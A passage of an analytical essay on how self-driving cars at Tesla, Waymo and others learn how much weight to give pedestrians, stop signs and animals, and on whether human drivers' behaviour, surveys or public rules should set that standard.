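Musk also chose to measure progress by how many miles a car travels before the person inside intervenes. On a test drive in April 2023, he intervened only by tapping the accelerator a couple of times when he thought the car was too cautious, including once when it was too deferential at a four-way stop. Engineers who tried to eliminate every such tap would make the car less patient with other people, including pedestrians waiting at the kerb, who have no similar way to slow it down.

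By 2025 Tesla had automated much of the selection of driving data. Its cars record far more driving than it can store, so, as Elluswamy explained in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, it picks out the useful part with small networks that look for particular situations and other programs that compare the model's predictions with what happened. A search for surprises could find a rare driver who stops to rescue a turtle or one who swerves to hit it, and Tesla still has to decide which to copy.

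### Adding rewards

Elluswamy also said that a model can look excellent at predicting recorded driving and still drive badly. *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a 2022 Waymo paper by Yiren Lu and colleagues, had described a remedy. They trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving, combining imitation with reinforcement learning that used simple penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. In the hardest test scenarios, this policy had more than 38 per cent fewer failures than one trained by imitation alone.

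In simplified form, the training maximises

$$\text{expected reward} + \lambda \times \text{average log-probability of the drivers' actions},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much imitation counts. Suppose a company adds a reward $r$ for yielding at the Las Vegas crossings, where 28 per cent of drivers yielded, and sets $\lambda$ to 1. The car's probability of yielding, $p$, is then the one that maximises

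$$rp + 0.28 \ln p + 0.72 \ln(1-p).$$

| Reward for yielding | How often the car yields |
|---|---|
| −1 (the company penalises the delay) | 15% |
| 0 | 28% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 5 | 86% |

Every row uses the same recordings. Penalising only collisions would leave the rate at 28 per cent if the pedestrian always waits on the kerb, because neither action would then cause a collision. Reinforcement learning with this penalty can therefore make a car much safer without making it more considerate than the drivers it copied.

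Other developers also combine the two methods. Nvidia's researchers trained Alpamayo-R1, a driving model they described in 2025, with penalties for collisions, jerky movement and departing from the human driver's path. They had to decide how much weight to give each penalty.

### Simulators and checks

Tesla trained another network to generate video from all eight cameras in response to steering and braking. Elluswamy said any kind of driving is good enough for training this simulator, because it also has to learn what follows from bad actions. The driving network can then practise in the simulator, and engineers can check whether it avoids collisions over long periods.

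They can also replay old mistakes with a newer network. In one recording from the talk, a Tesla passed what Elluswamy called "maybe a bit too close" to a pedestrian. In the replay, the newer network starts moving over as soon as the pedestrian emerges from behind a car. The wider margin may have come from better recordings or from a reward, but in either case Tesla had already decided that the old margin was a failure.

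Waymo described a similar arrangement in December 2025. One large model underlies its driving software, its simulator and a program called the Critic, which searches the cars' logs for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives to train on, and a separate system on the car checks the path the driving model proposes. Two months later, Waymo introduced a simulator that can generate scenes its cars have hardly ever encountered, such as an elephant in the road. Waymo has few if any recordings of people driving around elephants, so what the car learns to do there depends largely on what its engineers count as good driving.

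### Stop signs

Many drivers roll through stop signs when the way looks clear. In the 1980s, the psychologist Stuart McKelvie reported that 12 to 33 per cent of drivers in Quebec stopped completely when there was no cross-traffic, compared with 59 to 78 per cent when there was.

Tesla first wrote the habit of rolling through stop signs into its software by hand. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes a "rolling stop" function that it released in October 2020 to owners testing Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software. If the owner had turned the function on, the car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour. It could do so only if it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

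In January 2022 Tesla met twice with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Tesla then recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the rolling-stop function, although it knew of no crashes or injuries that the function had caused. The Drive notes that no federal rule covers rolling stops, but most states require drivers to stop completely.

The habit of rolling through stop signs came back through the training data. In August 2023 Musk broadcast a drive in a Tesla running FSD version 12, which had learned from video and had almost no hand-written driving rules. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports that at one junction the car slowed but drove over the painted stop marker without stopping. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted.

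During the drive, Elluswamy put the share of people who stop at 0.5 per cent, far below McKelvie's figures. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* says that Musk had first given the figure as 5 per cent, and that the correction referred to drivers who stop completely at *all* stop signs. That is a much stricter test. If drivers stopped fully at a quarter of signs, independently each time, the share who did so at four signs in a row would be

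$$0.25^4 \approx 0.4\%.$$

Tesla can also measure a car's speed exactly, whereas a roadside observer may count a very slow roll as a stop. Both sets of figures could therefore be right, but we can infer little from Tesla's about how many full stops were in its recordings.

Tesery's *Tesla's Unveiling of FSD V12*, a blog post from a seller of Tesla accessories, says that the lack of recorded full stops was a significant obstacle. The post is weak evidence that Tesla had to search for full stops, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. If 0.5 per cent of the recordings contain a full stop, a clone that samples from drivers' actions will stop fully once in 200 times. To make it stop fully 99 per cent of the time, engineers would have to count each full stop about 19,700 times as heavily as each rolling stop. If the true share is a quarter, they would have to count each full stop 297 times as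 heavily.

Adding more clips of full stops can also teach the network the wrong rule. McKelvie's figures suggest that many drivers stop because another car is coming, so a network trained on those clips might learn to stop for cars and still roll past the sign when the junction is empty. To prevent this, engineers would need clips of people stopping at empty junctions, which are even rarer.

Rolling past a stop sign is weak evidence that drivers don't care about other people. Hendrick (2000) found that, with no cross-traffic, 82 per cent of drivers stopped at a sign that local people considered appropriate, but only 37 per cent stopped at one they considered unnecessary. Many drivers seem to judge whether stopping would protect anyone. They may also overestimate how well they can see, and a legal duty to stop guards against that mistake. Teslarati, citing Isaacson, reported that American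 safety officials were studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate such habits.

Tesla later gave owners some control over how assertively the car drives, and in October 2025 it reintroduced a profile called Mad Max. Tesla promised higher speeds and more frequent lane changes in the release notes, according to EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025). Within a day, people had posted videos of cars in this mode driving more than 15 miles per hour over the limit and rolling through stop signs. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* argues that the software is deliberately breaking the law, since the cameras can read the signs. But a network can recognise a stop sign and still roll through it because most of the drivers it copied did so.

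A more serious case may have a different cause. Lambert (2026) reports in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that a Model 3 ran a stop sign in New Jersey and killed an 82-year-old man while its driver assistance was on, according to Tesla's own data. The human habit of rolling through stop signs could explain this if the car slowed to a few miles per hour, but if it never slowed, the software more likely missed the sign. The car's speed record and the software's list of detected signs would help settle which happened.

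### Pedestrians

Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives the company's latest overall figure. In a peer-reviewed study, Waymo's Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) found that over 56.7 million miles, the cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo's own staff produced these figures, but the differences are too large for any likely error in the comparison to explain.

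Lower injury rates don't show that self-driving cars value pedestrians more than human drivers do. A car that is never drunk, distracted or tired will hurt fewer people even if it gives pedestrians exactly the same weight as human drivers do. Injury rates also leave out close calls. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found some close calls involving pedestrians and cyclists.

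In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said its car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The car would have had more than five times as much energy at 14 miles per hour as at 6. If Waymo's estimate is right, faster braking spared the child a much worse injury, but that is a difference in skill, because any driver who sees a child in front of the car brakes as hard as possible. A driver's moral weighting affects an earlier choice, how fast to pass a school when cars block the view. The car's speed over the previous hundred metres, compared with the speeds of human drivers on the same street, would be better evidence of that weighting.

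There is much less evidence on yielding. In December 2024 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, filmed Waymo cars repeatedly failing to stop for him at a crossing in San Francisco. A Tesla owner writing for CleanTechnica (2026) says version 14 of Full Self-Driving anticipates pedestrians who are about to cross and stops for them. Neither account gives a rate to compare with human drivers'. Researchers could measure one by repeating the Portland or Las Vegas experiments on streets that both robotaxis and human drivers use.

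Companies seem to have made their cars less deferential. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Waymo's cars had begun to drive more like the people around them, and a Waymo manager said the aim was to make them "confidently assertive". The case for this, as Jalopnik explains it, is that other drivers in heavy city traffic keep cutting off a cautious car, so it makes no real progress.

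A more assertive car may be better at predicting what other people will do. If it correctly predicts that the driver on its left will wait, it can pull out without delaying anyone. But it may also go first because it gives less weight to other people's time. Researchers could tell these apart by comparing how often others had to brake or step back before and after the car became more assertive. If the car gets through faster and nobody else loses time, better prediction explains the change.

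The puddle example raises the same problem with oncoming traffic. When NHTSA opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving in October 2025, it had 18 complaints, two crash reports and two media reports alleging that Teslas had entered opposing lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way into a road. These are allegations, and they can't be turned into a rate without the number of miles driven. A car may cross the line by mistake, because it misread the markings, or it may cross to save time despite having little view of the road ahead, which puts other people at risk for the sake of speed. In December, NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the software, including how it handles traffic lights and stop signs.

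### A cat, a dog and a duck

In October 2025 a Waymo car in San Francisco killed KitKat, a cat well known to customers of a neighbourhood shop. *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026), a Daily Mail story, gives the competing accounts. Waymo said the cat darted under the car as it pulled away after picking up passengers. Surveillance footage that The New York Times published in December shows a bystander crouching by the front of the car, trying to coax the cat away from the tyre. The cat moved further underneath, and the car then drove away, running over it.

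A human driver might not have seen the cat either, but most would have wondered why someone was crouching in front of the car. Waiting a few more seconds would have been enough to avoid hitting the cat, so this looks more like a failure to detect the cat or understand the bystander than a decision that a cat wasn't worth the wait.

On 30 November, at about 8 p.m., another Waymo car in the city hit a small, unleashed dog, whose family later had it put down. Waymo confirmed that its car had made contact with the dog in the road. Without knowing when the car detected the dog and whether it braked, an outsider can't tell whether anyone could have avoided the collision.

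In the third case, in Austin in spring 2026, a car from Avride, a self-driving company that tests there, killed a duck near a park lake. Landymore (2026), in *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs*, quotes a resident who said that the car "didn't slow down or hesitate at all" and had just run a stop sign. Avride denied running the stop sign, saying its data showed complete stops at all relevant signs, but said it was still investigating. It also temporarily kept its cars off the roads around the lake.

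According to the witness, a person was sitting in the driver's seat with their hands off the wheel. If so, both the person and the computer failed to stop for the duck, and the video may not show why in either case.

| | Failure to detect or recognise | Low weighting | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | No cat in the log when the car set off | The log places a cat under the car, which sets off anyway | The software ignores anything beneath the car |
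| Dog | No dog in the log until too late to stop | The car detects the dog early and could brake safely, but hardly does | The software limits how hard it brakes for small objects |
| Duck | No object in the log, or one it took for litter | The car recognises a bird and doesn't slow | The software ignores objects below a certain size |

The columns describe what investigators might find in each company's logs and code, and nobody outside the companies has seen enough to tell which column applies. Tesla, Waymo and Avride don't appear to have published any rule about how small an animal their cars will brake for. Notebookcheck lists sixteen scenarios that Tesla has tested on closed courses. They include a stationary child, a crossing child and a dropped traffic cone, but no animal.

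Companies don't always release the records. Popa (2026) writes in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports on two crashes in which its cars were stationary in live traffic lanes.

The question is harder to answer for an end-to-end network, because it doesn't have to list the animals it detects. Elluswamy said that engineers can ask Tesla's network to mark the objects around the car or to explain in words why it acted. A marked duck would be good evidence that the network had detected one. An explanation in words would be weaker evidence, because a network can produce a plausible reason that didn't affect what the car did.

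### Musk and the "pet destroyers"

In an October 2026 interview with a Tesla owners' club, Musk said that "Waymos are like pet destroyers", though he acknowledged that Waymo might have improved. He said Tesla had solved the problem of seeing grey kittens on dark roads and would release an update, but he gave no release date or supporting data. Earlier that month, he had said that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin stopped operating at 11 p.m. because of this problem.

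The Daily Mail story reports NHTSA data for July 2025 to July 2026. Waymo reported at least nine crashes involving animals, six of them domestic animals, and Tesla reported one, involving a robotaxi with a human supervisor. But Waymo drives much more. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, puts its weekly mileage at seven times Tesla's. If that ratio had held all year, and Tesla's cars had hit animals as often per mile as Waymo's, Tesla would have had

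$$\frac{9}{7} \approx 1.3$$

such crashes. It reported one. Tesla's share of the miles may well have been smaller earlier in the year, which would make its record look worse. Closing at night also kept its cars off the road when pets are hardest to see.

The counts allow only a rough estimate of how often Waymo's cars hit animals. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* puts Waymo's driving at 4 million miles a week in late 2026. If Waymo never drove more than that in the reporting period, it covered at most about 230 million miles, and so reported an animal crash at least once every 26 million miles. There is no good comparable figure for human drivers, because people who run over a cat rarely report it to a road-safety agency. Robotaxi reports probably miss some animals too, since the company may never find out if a car runs over a kitten without detecting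 it.

Waymo and Tesla use different sensors, which affects how well their cars detect small animals. Potter reports that Waymo's latest system has 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars. The lidars measure distance with their own laser light, so they don't depend on street lamps. Tesla relies on cameras, and NHTSA is investigating 3.2 million Teslas over crashes in poor visibility. A Tesla that hits a grey kitten at midnight therefore probably failed to detect it. Darkness alone is a weaker explanation for a Waymo car hitting a dog at 8 p.m.

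Tesla's 11 p.m. closing time is better evidence of a moral weighting than any of the collisions. If Musk's explanation is right, Tesla knew its cars might not see pets and gave up several hours of fares a night to avoid running them over. But the company chose that weighting. The cars didn't learn it from human drivers, who drive at midnight even though they see worse than the cars do. The decision also doesn't show how much Tesla cares about animals for their own sake, since a company that feared only the headlines after another death like KitKat's would do the same.

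### Testing the software directly

Software is much easier to test than drivers are. The researchers in Ontario could hardly have asked the same driver to pass the same decoy a hundred times without revealing the experiment. Tesla can rerun one encounter repeatedly, and Elluswamy showed a simulation in which one car cuts across the Tesla's path while the rest of the scene stays the same. Engineers could use the same tool to replace a kitten with a plastic bag, change night to noon or remove the lorry behind.

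If the car stops for the kitten at noon but not at night, the problem is its perception. If it identifies the kitten correctly and still drives on, engineers can estimate its weighting as they would a driver's weighting for turtles, by reducing the delay that stopping would cause until the car brakes. The estimate would depend on how realistically the simulator represents kittens and brakes, so they would need to repeat some of the trials on a test track with a decoy.

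## Should drivers' behaviour set the standard?

Even if engineers could work out exactly how much drivers care about a pedestrian's wait or a turtle's life, after correcting for every failure of sight and reaction, they would still have to decide whether a self-driving car should act on those weightings. They could instead ask people how the car ought to treat others, or follow rules from a public body.

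### The case for following drivers

Drivers cope with situations that nobody thought to write a rule for. In *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), Germany's ethics commission decided that a car should damage property rather than injure people, but conceded that damaging some property could spill a tanker's oil or cut off a city's electricity. A driver who recognised the tanker would take the risk of a spill into account without a rule.

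Unlike people in surveys and simulators, drivers also bear the consequences of their choices, such as the time lost by stopping for a pedestrian. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, offer their participants' choices in a virtual car as guidelines for self-driving cars. The participants generally spared as many people as they could, but their own lives were not at risk, even in the trials that involved self-sacrifice.

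Finally, even if the company doesn't select the recordings, disagreement among drivers weakens the argument that copying them stops a few engineers from imposing their own values on everyone else. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* that a society is better described as several groups with different value systems than as one average. Suppose 60 per cent of drivers would give up at most 10 seconds to save a turtle and 40 per cent would give up at most 200. The average is 86 seconds. If saving a turtle would delay the car by 50 seconds, a car that follows the average will brake, and a car that follows the majority will drive on. The engineers have to choose which to follow, and they can't work that out from the drivers' weightings.

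### What drivers' weightings leave out

Recordings of driving show how people treat others while driving. Suppose everyone counts a stranger's time at half their own, and stopping at a crossing would delay a driver by 5 seconds and save a pedestrian 8. The driver counts the pedestrian's wait as 4 seconds and carries on. The pedestrian counts the driver's delay as 2.5 seconds and thinks the car should stop. Both use the same weighting, but a car that learned it from drivers would always count the pedestrian's time at half the driver's. Someone who drove and walked equally often would save 3 seconds over every two encounters if all cars stopped.

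A designer could correct for this by counting both people's time equally, but would then be applying a moral principle that wasn't learned from the drivers. The correction matters most for those who never drive, such as young children and animals.

The driver might disown even a weighting that was recovered exactly. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that revealed preferences mix people's values with impulses and social pressure. The driver who passed the turtle because they were late, and regretted it that evening, may really have cared less about turtles at the time. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) warns that a machine which only imitates people can copy their oversights instead of serving their interests. It recommends building in principles of rational choice that nearly everyone accepts, such as the rule against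 cyclic preferences. That wouldn't help with the late driver, whose choices may be consistent.

Engineers could use only the weightings of drivers who weren't in a hurry, but they would then be relying on a theory of mistakes.

Drivers in an emergency also have an excuse that a machine lacks. The German commission notes that a driver who killed one person to save several would be acting unlawfully, but not necessarily culpably. A court can consider the circumstances afterwards, but the commission doubts that anyone can program such judgements beforehand. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, quotes the philosopher Patrick Lin, who points out that designers can think their decisions through in advance, which makes them more answerable when something goes wrong.

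An excuse such as panic means that a driver isn't to blame for a wrong action. A car that copies the action does the same wrong without the panic that excused it. A justification, however, makes the action right, and it can apply to a machine too. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), the engineer Chris Gerdes gives the example of crossing a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist when nothing is coming the other way. If that is justified for a driver, it is also justified for a car.

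The argument from excuses applies only to emergencies. A driver who waits for the last chicken to cross has time to decide and needs no excuse, so the argument gives no reason to ignore that driver's patience.

### When people's statements conflict

People answering a question about self-driving cars can take their time, and can answer as pedestrians as well as drivers. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that AI should follow what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter, rather than their aggregated preferences. For cars, this would mean asking people what they want both from a car they are riding in and from one coming towards them.

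People's moral judgements can differ a great deal from what they would choose for themselves. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys, each of between 182 and 451 Americans. In the first, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval fell to 23 per cent when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, so the number of lives saved did matter to people. They were much less keen to buy a car that worked this way.

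| What people rated | Median answer out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The most moral programming, from 0 (always protect the passenger) to 100 (minimise deaths) | 85 |
| Likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and a relative to minimise deaths | 19 |
| Likelihood of buying a car that protects its passengers | 50 |
| Likelihood of buying a car if the government requires it to minimise deaths | 21 |
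| Likelihood of buying a car without that requirement | 59 |

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person would like everyone else's car to minimise deaths but their own car to protect them. In another of the surveys, people divided 100 points between different ways of programming a car. They gave a car that would kill its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points when judging its morality, 50 when imagining other people owning it, and 33 when considering buying it themselves.

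That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people on average opposed a law that would bind everyone, even though it would stop others from taking advantage of their sacrifice. Average support was somewhere between 33 and 46 out of 100 even when the law would apply only to software and each sacrifice would save ten lives.

These views can be consistent. Someone can admire people who give a kidney to a stranger, decide not to give one, and oppose a law requiring it. But a designer who wants to follow people's considered statements has to choose between what people call moral, what they would buy and what they would allow the law to require.

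The choice of rule could lead to more deaths, because people who dislike the rule may keep driving themselves. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some region, self-driving cars that protect their passengers would kill 100, and cars that minimise deaths would kill 99. If a law required cars that minimise deaths and this delayed the switch by a year, about 900 more people would die. The law would then save one life a year, so it would take 900 years to make up for the delay. Bonnefon and colleagues raise the same worry, though they add that opinions so early in a debate may not last. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) also cautions against drawing early conclusions from surveys of such opinions.

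Roff has a more basic objection, that surveys measure what people think and not what is right. She is correct, but recordings of drivers don't show what is right either. A survey at least lets people say that the usual behaviour is wrong.

### Rules made in public

Public rules have the advantage that everyone can read and debate them before a car acts on them. They can also overrule a popular preference. Visitors to the Moral Machine strongly favoured the young over the old, but the German commission's rules prohibit choosing between victims by age, gender or physical or mental condition.

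The commission allows programming that reduces the total number of injuries if this lowers every road user's risk equally. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand because nobody knows who will be among the few it harms. A program that sometimes sacrificed pedestrians to save larger groups of passengers would fail this condition, because it would not lower the risk of someone who never travels by car. The commission also rejects killing one person to save several others, but its members couldn't agree about cases in which all of those people are already in danger.

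On self-sacrifice, the commission's position is closer to what Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents wanted to buy than to what they called moral. It says nobody has a duty to die for others. In its example, a car on a hillside road must either hit children playing there or drive over the edge. It is wary of letting a programmer decide this in advance, because the passenger would lose the right to choose. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, says more bluntly in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that programmers should not make life-and-death choices. But Gerdes points out that a car in such a situation will do something even if nobody designed its response.

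Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, self-driving cars must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, rather than average ones. The Department for Transport explained that the average includes people who are distracted, impaired or drunk. In June 2026, its *Automated vehicles* (2026) set out ten draft principles for deciding whether a car meets the standard. Comments close on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

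The tenth draft principle is directly relevant to imitation learning because it covers companies that rely on data from human drivers to show that their cars are safe. Those drivers should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow traffic rules. Recordings of people rolling through stop signs would not qualify. This requirement keeps much of the tacit judgement in human driving and removes some of its worst faults.

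Drivers can be sober, attentive and law-abiding and still be inconsiderate, so keeping only the recordings of such drivers would not remove all inconsiderate driving. In Oregon, drivers who pass someone waiting at the kerb break no law, so their recordings would be kept, along with any racial bias in whom they stop for. The sixth draft principle, that cars should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group, does not cover longer waits at the kerb, because waiting there is not a risk of injury.

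The seventh draft principle, that cars should be considerate around pedestrians, children, older people and disabled people, comes closer. The department rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, partly because too few self-driving cars are on British roads to measure whether they meet it. Judging behaviour also has the advantage that it can cover courtesy as well as crashes. However, "considerate" doesn't specify how many seconds a car should give up. Edelman and colleagues criticise values written as plain text for this vagueness, because designers have to keep patching the principles when they fail in new situations.

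### Traffic law instead of weighing lives

Gerdes, who worked on the problem with Ford, thinks engineers can avoid most of these questions. He wants cars to obey traffic law and meet the duty of care that road users owe one another, breaking the law only when necessary to avoid a collision. On this view, a car should not speed just because human drivers do.

If another road user runs a red light in front of the car, the car should do everything it can to avoid hitting them without endangering anyone else. Gerdes asks why a car should swerve away from a cyclist and into a driver who was obeying the law. Under this rule, the car never compares the value of the two lives. He thinks it couldn't do so reliably anyway, because nobody can predict how each collision would turn out.

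This is a good answer to the trolley problem, and it gives people who follow the rules a reason to trust the car. But ordinary driving still requires weighing time against risk. Gerdes says the duty of care comes down to simple rules such as keeping a safe distance and driving at a "reasonable and prudent speed". Suppose a car passes a row of parked vehicles near a school. Slowing from 17 to 10 miles per hour for 100 metres would add about 9 seconds. Anyone who calls 17 miles per hour prudent has decided that those 9 seconds are worth more than the reduction in risk to a child who might run out.

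The rule can also be too rigid. On a road where crossing the centre line is illegal, the car would have to drive through Elluswamy's puddle or wait, even if the oncoming lane was empty for a kilometre.

### Counting animals

The German commission requires cars to accept harm to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. When injury to people "can be ruled out", the commission puts protecting highly developed animals ahead of preventing ordinary property damage, because these animals are sentient.

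Taken literally, that condition would almost never hold, because braking for a dog, even on an open road, always carries some risk that another car will run into the back. Driving faster also adds risk. Suppose speeding up to save passengers 10 seconds is exactly as likely to injure someone as braking gently for a dog. Programming a car to take the first risk but not the second would put 10 seconds of its passengers' time above the dog's life. The commission surely didn't intend this, but its ranking of people above animals doesn't prevent it.

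The philosopher Peter Singer and his co-author Yip Fai Tse argue that designers should count animals' interests directly. In their view, any being that can feel pain has an interest in avoiding it, and similar interests deserve equal consideration regardless of species. This doesn't make all lives equally valuable, since some beings have more to lose by dying. *AI ethics*, a forum post about their paper, quotes their conclusion that self-driving cars offer "a potential solution to an old ethical problem" and bring new responsibilities.

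The responsibilities are new partly because better sensors make it cheaper to be careful. In the Australian national park, a driver who slowed down on every trip would have spent about 21 hours for each animal saved, because most trips involved no collision. A car that can detect animals beside the road needs to slow only when one is there. If one in twenty of those animals would otherwise have been hit, and slowing costs 20 seconds each time, the cost per animal is

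$$20 \times 20 = 400 \text{ seconds},$$

or less than 7 minutes. A driver who would spend ten minutes rescuing a wallaby should want the car to slow down. Acting on drivers' own weightings could therefore save many animals that those drivers now kill.

Using drivers' behaviour as the standard would help some species more than others. Drivers in several experiments hit snakes more often than turtles, and a car that learned their weightings exactly would also learn their dislike of snakes. On Singer and Tse's principle, that dislike is irrelevant, and the car should try equally hard to avoid a snake and a turtle if they would suffer equally under a tyre.

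Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, reject several objections to including animals in such guidelines. One objection is that duties to people are more pressing. On the road, this is a strong reason not to swerve at speed, but a weak reason not to slow down when nobody is behind. Another is that people disagree too much about how to treat animals. *Seen but overlooked* replies that most people seem to agree that animals' interests count to some extent, as animal welfare laws show. That is enough to settle cases in which drivers give up almost nothing by taking care, such as moving over slightly for a turtle on the centre line, but not how long a car full of people should wait for geese.

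None of the ten British draft principles mentions animals, but the first requires cars to follow the Highway Code, under which drivers should pass animals slowly and be ready to stop.

### Are preferences the wrong target?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences, whether people reveal them by acting or by answering questions. People form preferences from their values, norms and reasons, and these preferences change with the situation, are sometimes incomplete, and can be morally unacceptable. A preference is therefore evidence of what matters to someone, but AI should aim to meet standards that suit its role, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards. The paper's example of such a standard for self-driving cars is following the rules of the road.

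Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some training already asks people to judge by a standard. People who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge how helpful or harmless the answers are, not which they would personally enjoy. The people who scored possible paths for Waymo, and the Tesla graders who looked for five-star driving, were also applying a standard. On this view, Tesla's five stars are flawed because they represent only the passenger's standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that those most exposed to a harm should sometimes have more say in judging it, which at a crossing would mean pedestrians.

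*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up this critique and traces the practice of training AI on preferences back to revealed preference theory. But a defender of preferences can reply that a rule requiring cars to be considerate leaves open whether to give up 3 seconds or 30, and that people negotiating the rule would have to look at what drivers and pedestrians do and say. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept most of this, because they allow machines to learn a reward function for narrow tasks without sharp moral dilemmas, where people are willing to trade one value against another, such as time against comfort. Deciding when to brake for a red light is such a task, though deciding whether to brake for a turtle fits the description less well.

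The negotiations might also fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that people can agree on norms more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome, and that where people don't agree, a machine could follow the norms they would have agreed to. But someone would have to predict those norms, and if a car company did, it would regain much of the discretion the negotiations were supposed to remove.

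Who takes part in setting the standard matters a great deal, but participants can also protect interests that none of them represents. The German commission's fourteen members included managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, the president of the country's main automobile club and the chairman of its consumer federation. None was listed as coming from an organisation for pedestrians, cyclists or animals. The commission still forbade drivers and passengers from sacrificing people who had no part in creating the risk, and it put animals ahead of property.
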